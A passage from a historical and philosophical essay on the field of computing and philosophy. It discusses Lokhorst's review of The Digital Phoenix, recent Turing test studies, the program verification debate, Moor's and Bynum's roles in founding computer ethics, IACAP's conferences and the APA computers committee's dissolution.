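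Bedau acknowledged that nobody, including his own side, had run Gould's experiment, because nobody knew how to build a system that evolves in the open-ended way that life on Earth does. He also suggested that the flexibility of human thought might emerge from many simple parts, as a flock does, but admitted that he had no model of it.

### Philosophical modelling

Patrick Grim's chapter in the second book, *Philosophy for Computers: Some Explorations in Philosophical Modeling*, is about this way of working. Grim later co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computational philosophy, published in 2020 and substantially revised in 2024. The entry shows how far modelling has spread, particularly into the study of how groups form beliefs.

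One of the entry's examples is a model by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause. Each agent starts with a random opinion between 0 and 1, then repeatedly moves to the average of all opinions within a set distance of its own. This threshold represents how different an opinion can be before people stop considering it. In typical runs where only the threshold changes, 0.01 leaves many small groups, 0.15 produces two permanent camps, and 0.25 brings everyone to a consensus.

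Real societies may not work like this, but models of this kind have already helped clarify what "polarization" means. According to the entry, Bramson and colleagues found in 2017 that writers had been using the word in several senses, and that different models capture different ones. This supports Pollock's second reason for writing programs.

### Deep Blue and the Turing test

Moor's chapter treats computing as a subject for philosophy. Lokhorst gives its title as *Assessing Artificial Intelligence: Chess and the Turing Test*, but a bookseller's contents list has *Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Critics*. The bookseller's title is more likely to be right, since booksellers usually get such lists from the publisher, and Lokhorst's version sounds like a description of the chapter.

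The chapter discusses two public tests of AI. In one, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov, and beat him in 1997. The other was the Loebner Prize, an annual contest from 1991 for programs that try to pass as human in conversation. Dennett, who chaired the prize committee, wrote in his foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008) that the contest was a "truncated, dumbed down version" of Turing's test. According to Lokhorst, both tests made clear how different the AI of the day was from human intelligence.

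In chess, the difference was that Deep Blue relied on calculating very fast. According to the magazine *Distillations*, Deep Blue's developers added a safeguard that made it play a random move when it could not work out the best one. Kasparov mistook one of these moves for a sign of human intelligence.

The evidence from conversation has changed since 2003. Turing had predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. The publisher of Moor's 2003 collection on the Turing test described this prediction as "unfulfilled". In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people talk for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then choose the human. When the researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, people chose it 73% of the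 time, so they were right only 27% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. That is only seven percentage points below the 30% needed to meet Turing's prediction, which suggests that he did not set the mark very high.

Longer conversations may be harder for machines. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the program for the human. But they tested GPT-4, an older model, so the extra time may not explain the difference. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), researchers ran the test in Finnish, expecting the language and culture to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing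 gap*, ran 72,191 tests on six tasks, including conversation and describing images. They found that the gap between humans and AI is narrowing, which implies that some of it remains.

So nobody can now argue that machines lack humanlike intelligence because they fail at conversation, but it doesn't follow that they have it. In a 1976 article, Moor had argued that passing the Turing test would be good evidence of thinking rather than a definition of it, and such evidence is defeasible. The newsletter article *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026), from Popular AI, reports that models became more convincing when told to behave like ordinary people instead of polished assistants. If judges were responding mainly to manner, that is an undercutting defeater, which weakens the link between passing and thinking without showing that the machines do not think.

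### Can anyone prove that a program works?

In his chapter, James Fetzer looks back on a dispute he started by arguing that no proof can guarantee how a real computer will behave. He wrote in his 1991 article *Philosophical aspects of program verification* that the debate had "raged" for more than two years.

Program verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. The idea is nearly as old as the computer, and the reading list in *Philosophy of Computer Science* starts with a paper by Turing from 1949. Such a proof shows that the program will have a certain property if the machine carries out each instruction as described. No proof can guarantee that a particular machine will do so, because the machine is a physical object. Chips overheat and wear out, and stray radiation can change a stored 0 to a 1. Engineers can test for these faults.

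Fetzer's critics could reply that they never claimed otherwise. In *Program and Code*, Hähnle (2022) separates the program, a mathematical object, from the code, which runs on a device and produces signals. He thinks this distinction refutes a well-known claim, probably Fetzer's, that verification is impossible. The distinction does show that verification is possible as mathematics, but people who fly in aeroplanes depend on the code, and Fetzer was right about code. *On the Mutual Dependence Between Formal Methods and Empirical Testing* (2020) takes the middle position that proofs of correctness have to rely on an analysis of physical processes, and tests need a formal specification.

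Suppose a computer checks every step of a proof that a software library can never crash with a memory error. This does not by itself answer Fetzer, because the proof is about a mathematical description of the software and how it runs. If a chip has a manufacturing fault, the program may still crash even though the proof is valid, and proving the same thing about more libraries would not change this. Anyone who trusts the result is also already trusting some hardware, because a computer checked the proof.

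Such a proof also doesn't cover anything its author left out of the specification. A library that never causes a memory error can still give wrong answers. Unlike the limitation Fetzer described, this one would remain even on a perfect machine.

Fetzer's point is correct but fairly modest. Geometry can't guarantee that a bridge will stand, but engineers still use it. Most security flaws are software mistakes rather than hardware faults, so proofs that eliminate whole classes of mistakes are very useful. In computing, the old gap between mathematics and the world is easy to overlook because people use "program" for both the written text and the process running on the machine.

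### What dated and what lasted

The chapters on teaching and communication in Part II of the first book include *Teaching Philosophy in CyberSpace* and *The APA Internet Bulletin Board and Web Site*. Lokhorst picked out two points from Part II that might interest ethicists, though few readers would need to be told either today: multimedia CD-ROMs are ideal for presenting moral cases in detail, and a surprising amount of law is available on the web.

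The second book's chapter on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by Colin Allen, Uri Nodelman and Edward Zalta, is also about putting philosophy on the web, but the encyclopedia is still running. Lokhorst was already referring readers to it in 1999 for Copeland's articles on the Church-Turing thesis and on Prior. The chapter's subtitle calls it a "dynamic reference work", meaning that its entries can change after publication, but it also keeps the old versions. A reader can compare the current entry on the Turing test, which cites work from 2020, with an archived edition from 2003, and can still check a footnote that cites the older text.

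The encyclopedia project lasted while the other chapters became dated, probably because its founders had dealt with the problem of online material going out of date, and their solution did not depend on any particular software. The web-teaching chapters described what philosophers could do with the software of the mid-1990s.

### Lokhorst's verdict

Lokhorst called *The Digital Phoenix* a fine survey. He thought every undergraduate should read William Lycan's argument that machines could have experiences, and he highly recommended Bynum's chapter as a brief introduction to computer ethics. In it, Bynum predicted that global networks would turn computer ethics into a broader "global information ethics", covering issues such as global laws and the gap between the information rich and the information poor. But Lokhorst could not make sense of Eric Steinhart's *Digital Metaphysics*, in which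 Steinhart seemed to him to claim both that the world consists of machines more powerful than Turing machines and that it consists of finite machines.

He also had trouble with Selmer Bringsjord's argument that people can do more than any Turing machine, partly because a cut-and-paste error had removed the crucial passage. As far as Lokhorst could tell, the argument depends on the idea that people can recognise an interesting story, though no program could list all the interesting ones. A program that could recognise them could also list them, by generating every possible text and testing each one, so people would be doing something that no program can. Lokhorst thought this too weak a basis for such a strong conclusion. Bringsjord would have to show both that people can judge every possible story and that no program could produce the list, and neither is obvious.

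Lokhorst found four topics missing from the book. *CyberPhilosophy* dealt with some of them, as its contents list shows.

| Missing in 1998 | Closest chapter in 2002 | Filled? |
|---|---|---|
| The influence of the computer metaphor on the philosophy of mind | John Barker on computer modelling and folk psychology, the everyday explanation of behaviour by beliefs and desires | Partly |
| The exchange between logic and AI | Lokhorst and van den Hoven on deontic logic | Partly |
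| The philosophy of virtual reality and hypertext | Ess on computer-mediated communication | No |
| Patrick Grim's computer modelling | Grim's own chapter | Yes |

On logic and AI, Lokhorst had listed seven kinds of logic that both philosophers and computer scientists were studying. *CyberPhilosophy* has a chapter on one of them, co-written by Lokhorst.

His other complaint, that no one in the first book dissented from the whole trend, holds even though Dreyfus wrote for the book. Dreyfus argued against AI by discussing computers at length, which is what Bynum and Moor wanted philosophers to do. Bedau even cites him to support the point that traditional AI programs fail to cope with unexpected circumstances.

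In an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, Dennett described philosophers who had looked briefly at AI and decided it offered them only ancient errors "replayed in a glitzy new medium". A chapter by one of these dissenters would have given Lokhorst what he wanted.

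## What part did Moor and Bynum play in founding the field?

Floridi dates the American Philosophical Association's Committee on Philosophy and Computers to 1985. Its charge, reprinted in the *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Computers* (2018), was to circulate practical information and advise the association's board, not to do philosophy about computers. Neither Moor nor Bynum seems to have created the committee, but Bynum later chaired it, according to LittleSis' short online biography, *Terrell Bynum*. Moor may have chaired it too, though Dartmouth's obituary lists him as president of three other societies and doesn't mention the committee.

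Both men mattered much more to computer ethics. Bynum's special issue of *Metaphilosophy*, *Computers and Ethics*, came out in October 1985. In *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics*, Bynum (2000) writes that it quickly became the best-selling issue in the journal's history. He was praising his own work, but as editor he would have known the sales figures. In *Computer Ethics*, a review for a newsletter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Sesnovich (1986) found philosophy "tough going" but recommended the issue to newcomers as "an excellent first source".

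The articles covered much more than professional conduct. John Snapper asked whether the law should hold a machine liable for harm, and William Bechtel considered whether computers could one day bear moral responsibility for their decisions. Deborah Johnson criticized the usual arguments for letting people own programs. In an appendix, Bynum argued against the view that beliefs and desires depend on biochemistry, a view that implies no machine could have them.

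### Moor's policy vacuum

In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), Moor defines the subject by its policy vacuums, the situations that no existing rule covers. He argues that people can rarely fill one just by applying a moral theory. To decide who may copy a program, for example, lawmakers first need to know whether a program is more like a book, which copyright protects; a process, which a patent protects; or an idea, which nobody owns. Stealing an office computer creates no policy vacuum, because people already know what theft is.

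Moor then argues that computers are revolutionary because of their "logical malleability", meaning that people can shape them to do any activity that they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and the logical steps between them. He says that being cheap and common isn't enough to make computers revolutionary, because pencils are too, and neither is getting smaller and faster, because can openers have also improved. He concludes from this malleability that computers will spread almost everywhere and that policy vacuums will follow.

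Moor expected this to happen in two stages, as he thought the Industrial Revolution had. At first people ask how well a computer does a familiar job, such as counting votes. Later the computer changes the job, and people have to ask what the job is. During the 1984 American presidential election, television networks used computers to project the winner while more than half the states were still voting, so people had to ask what a fair election was. *The Digital Phoenix* seems to apply the same idea to philosophy, where computers begin as professional tools and later change the concepts.

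However, computers could spread everywhere without raising many new kinds of problems. Johnson thought computers only gave a "new twist" to familiar issues such as ownership, power, privacy and responsibility. One of Moor's examples supports her view better than his. A programmer made a bank's computer pay the fractions of a cent left over from interest calculations into his own account, which Moor admits is ordinary stealing. Software ownership is a better example for Moor, because the usual property rules don't apply until someone has decided what a program is. Johnson and Moor may not have disagreed much, since Moor also thought that justifying a new policy required general ethical theory.

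Even Moor's critics tended to start from his article. Floridi and Sanders begin *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics* with his idea of a policy vacuum, then discuss five positions on the field's foundations, including the view that it can have none.

### From logic software to the computational turn

The conferences had a different origin, for which IACAP's *History* gives most of the credit to Patrick Suppes. His program VALID taught logic in the 1970s and showed what computers could do for philosophy teaching. When personal computers arrived, more philosophers began writing teaching software. They discussed their work at a teaching conference in Toledo in 1984 and at an APA session in 1985, then held their own workshop at Cleveland State University in March 1986.

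The programme in IACAP's *Workshop for Developers of CAI in Philosophy at Cleveland State University* is almost entirely about computer-assisted instruction (CAI). A speaker from Stanford described fourteen years of teaching introductory logic entirely by computer. Moor demonstrated BERTIE-II, a program for teaching proofs, and promised "encouraging, though somewhat sobering" results from a study at Dartmouth. Even the sessions on AI and computer ethics were about how to teach those subjects. Dipert and Croy, who later wrote for *CyberPhilosophy*, both gave sessions on logic software.

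The surviving programmes list Moor and Bynum as follows, with Moor's leadership of the 1988 meeting added from Dartmouth's obituary.

| Year | Host | Moor | Bynum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Cleveland State | Demonstrates BERTIE-II, joins a panel | Not listed |
| 1988 | Dartmouth | Leads the conference, shows logic software with Bedau | Not listed |
| 1991 | Southern Connecticut | Joins a panel on logic software | His research centre hosts; he chairs a panel |
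| 1995 | Carnegie Mellon | Not listed | Speaks on computer ethics, reports for the APA committee |
| 1996 | Carnegie Mellon | Opens the conference with Bynum | Opens the conference with Moor |
| 1997 | Carnegie Mellon | Keynote on AI | Keynote on computer ethics |

By 1988 the conference had broadened. According to IACAP's *Third Annual Computers and Philosophy Conference at Dartmouth College*, John Kemeny, who had once questioned Moor about his course without lectures, gave a keynote called "Computers Revolutionize the Classroom". The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the other keynote, arguing against connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple brain-like units. Other speakers discussed the Turing test and the theory that mental states are defined by what they do.

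The 1991 meeting was probably Bynum's project, though not his alone. He announced it to an email discussion group (Bynum 1991, *6th Computing & Philosophy Conf. Program*), and his colleague Steven Gold took the registrations. The APA committee sponsored it. Bynum scheduled it back to back with a five-day conference on computing and values, which he chaired with Maner, and offered a one-day programme for philosophers who couldn't stay all week.

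Bynum's announcement listed "the impact of computing upon basic philosophical concepts" first and named nine such concepts. Four of them (knowledge, truth, reasoning and consciousness) are also among the eight on the first page of *The Digital Phoenix*, so the book's central claim was already in circulation seven years earlier. The conference itself gave the topic less prominence. The session on philosophical concepts, held on the last morning, had three papers, and only one, on expert systems and knowledge, was clearly about a concept on the list, while logic and logic software took up two sessions.

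After 1992 the conferences settled at Carnegie Mellon, where Robert Cavalier ran them, and became closely tied to the book. IACAP's *CAP 1995 at Carnegie Mellon University* lists at least eight of the book's 24 authors on the programme, including Pollock, Danielson and Steinhart. IACAP's programme for the next year began with Bynum and Moor speaking on "How Computers Are Changing Philosophy", which became the book's subtitle. Ess (1997), in *Computers and Philosophy*, announced that the 1997 presentations would "revolve around topics covered by" Bynum and Moor's volume, which Blackwell published the following February. At that meeting, according to IACAP's *CAP 1997 at Carnegie Mellon University*, Bynum chaired a session in which Barnette, Hinman and Cavalier presented the APA committee's survey of computer technology. All three also wrote for the practical half of the book.

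The series then spread abroad, with meetings in Glasgow and Canberra in 2003. Members ratified IACAP's constitution in 2004.

### Who founded what?

IACAP lists Cavalier as its founder. Its history includes the meetings at Moor's and Bynum's universities but mentions neither man, and neither has been president of IACAP. They hosted early conferences and spoke at many of them, but so did others, and Cavalier kept the series going long enough for it to become an association.

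Moor has a much better claim to have defined computer ethics. Daily Nous calls him one of its founding fathers because of the 1985 article, and *James Moor's Privacy Framework* credits the article with defining and shaping the young field. He was not the first to work in it. Bynum names Norbert Wiener as the founder because his books from 1948 and 1950 foresaw the social effects of automation. But Bynum also writes that the subject then went almost undeveloped until the mid-1960s, and Wiener never used the name "computer ethics", so "forerunner" seems a better word. Maner, who coined the name, gave workshops around America. Moor explained what made the problems a subject of their own, and Bynum got people to write about them and published the results.

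By Bynum's account, Johnson's *Computer Ethics* (1985) became the standard text in university courses and set the research agenda for nearly a decade. Moor also co-wrote a very successful textbook, but it was on logic (*The Logic Book*).

It is harder to say who founded computing and philosophy as a whole, but the field existed before *The Digital Phoenix*. Sloman had announced a revolution in 1978, and Burkholder's collection came out six years before Bynum and Moor's. Bynum and Moor made a valuable contribution by giving a scattered group of people a clear statement of what they had in common and persuading well-known philosophers from outside the group to appear alongside them.

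The prizes reflect this fairly well. The APA set up the Barwise Prize, named after the logician Jon Barwise, for lasting contributions to philosophy and computing. IACAP's list of winners starts with Suppes in 2002 and includes Johnson in 2004, Moor in 2006 and Bynum in 2008. Bynum's year is slightly uncertain, because Floridi's *APA Barwise Prize* (2009), a blog post about winning the prize himself, lists the earlier winners only up to 2007. Bynum also won IACAP's Covey Award for senior scholars in 2011, and Johnson won it in 2018. The committee that Bynum had chaired chose the Barwise winners, so the prize is partly the field recognising its own organisers. Moor's last honour, the Future of Life Award, came from outside this group. He received it in December 2024, three months after his death, for helping to lay the foundations of ethics and safety for AI and computers.

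### How people used the books

Philosophers such as Floridi and Ess used the two collections mainly as works to cite. But the Dutch philosopher Philip Brey and his fellow editors of *Current Issues in Computing and Philosophy* cited Burkholder when they wrote about the computational turn.

There is little evidence that either book became a standard course text. A collection of 26 short essays on topics from metaphysics to bulletin boards would have been awkward to teach from, and the practical chapters aged quickly. *The Digital Phoenix* also appeared in Italian, as *La Fenice digitale*. Hinman's CV at the University of San Diego lists the translation under both of his chapters, one on ethics websites and the other an APA report, so the Italian edition apparently kept at least some of the practical material.

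### The end of the committee

By autumn 2018, the APA had decided to dissolve its computers committee on 30 June 2020. The committee's chair, Marcello Guarini, and vice-chair, Peter Boltuc, defended its work in the newsletter. They called the committee's original charge "badly out of date" because it had long since moved on to robot ethics, machine consciousness, the philosophy of information and many other subjects. The committee had organised a session at each of the APA's three regional meetings that year. It had also continued its practical work, publishing statements on open-access journals and massive online courses, and advising on job interviews when many departments were holding them over Skype.

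Guarini and Boltuc proposed a new charge for the committee, which was to provide forums for the "critical and creative examination" of information, computation and related technologies. They admitted that the committee had been asked to revise its charge years before and had debated the revision since at least 2006 without finishing it, which they blamed on "the large number of good ideas".

The APA's reasons are known only at second hand. In a comment on Leiter Reports' *Why did the APA Board terminate the "Committee on Philosophy and Law"*, the outgoing chair of the law committee recalls that the board closed both committees at the same time, by email, without warning or consultation. When members pressed for an explanation, they heard roughly that nobody needed the law committee any more. Another former member had heard that the committee existed to connect philosophers with lawyers, but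 that philosophy of law had become a normal part of the curriculum and its sessions had become ordinary philosophy sessions.

If the board reasoned the same way about computers, Guarini and Boltuc's defence may have hurt their case. They wanted to show that the committee did real philosophy rather than just circulating information, but the board could reply that real philosophy doesn't need a committee. The law chair thought this reasoning short-sighted, since many law schools still had no trained philosophers and the law committee needed almost nothing from the APA beyond two sessions at each meeting. Guarini and Boltuc could have made a similar case, because their sessions and newsletter brought in psychologists and computer scientists whom philosophers might not otherwise have met.

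The committee seems to have closed on schedule. According to the American Philosophical Association's *Aaron Sloman Awarded the 2020 Barwise Prize* (2020), one of its last acts was to honour Sloman, who had predicted 42 years earlier that philosophers who ignored AI would soon be incompetent. The prize continued after the committee closed, and Philosophy News' *APA announces fall 2025 prize winners* names the logician Dana Scott as the winner for 2025 and Shannon Vallor, who works on the ethics of technology, for 2026.

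IACAP also still holds conferences, including one in 2025 at the University of Twente, jointly with AISB, a British society for AI research. It scheduled the next for July 2026 at the University of Kansas. The call for papers, which appears with IACAP's *2026 Simon Award Winner*, lists special tracks on automation in science and on what we can learn from machine learning systems. A third track covers how philosophers should use language models in their research and teaching, a topic that would have fitted the APA committee's original charge.
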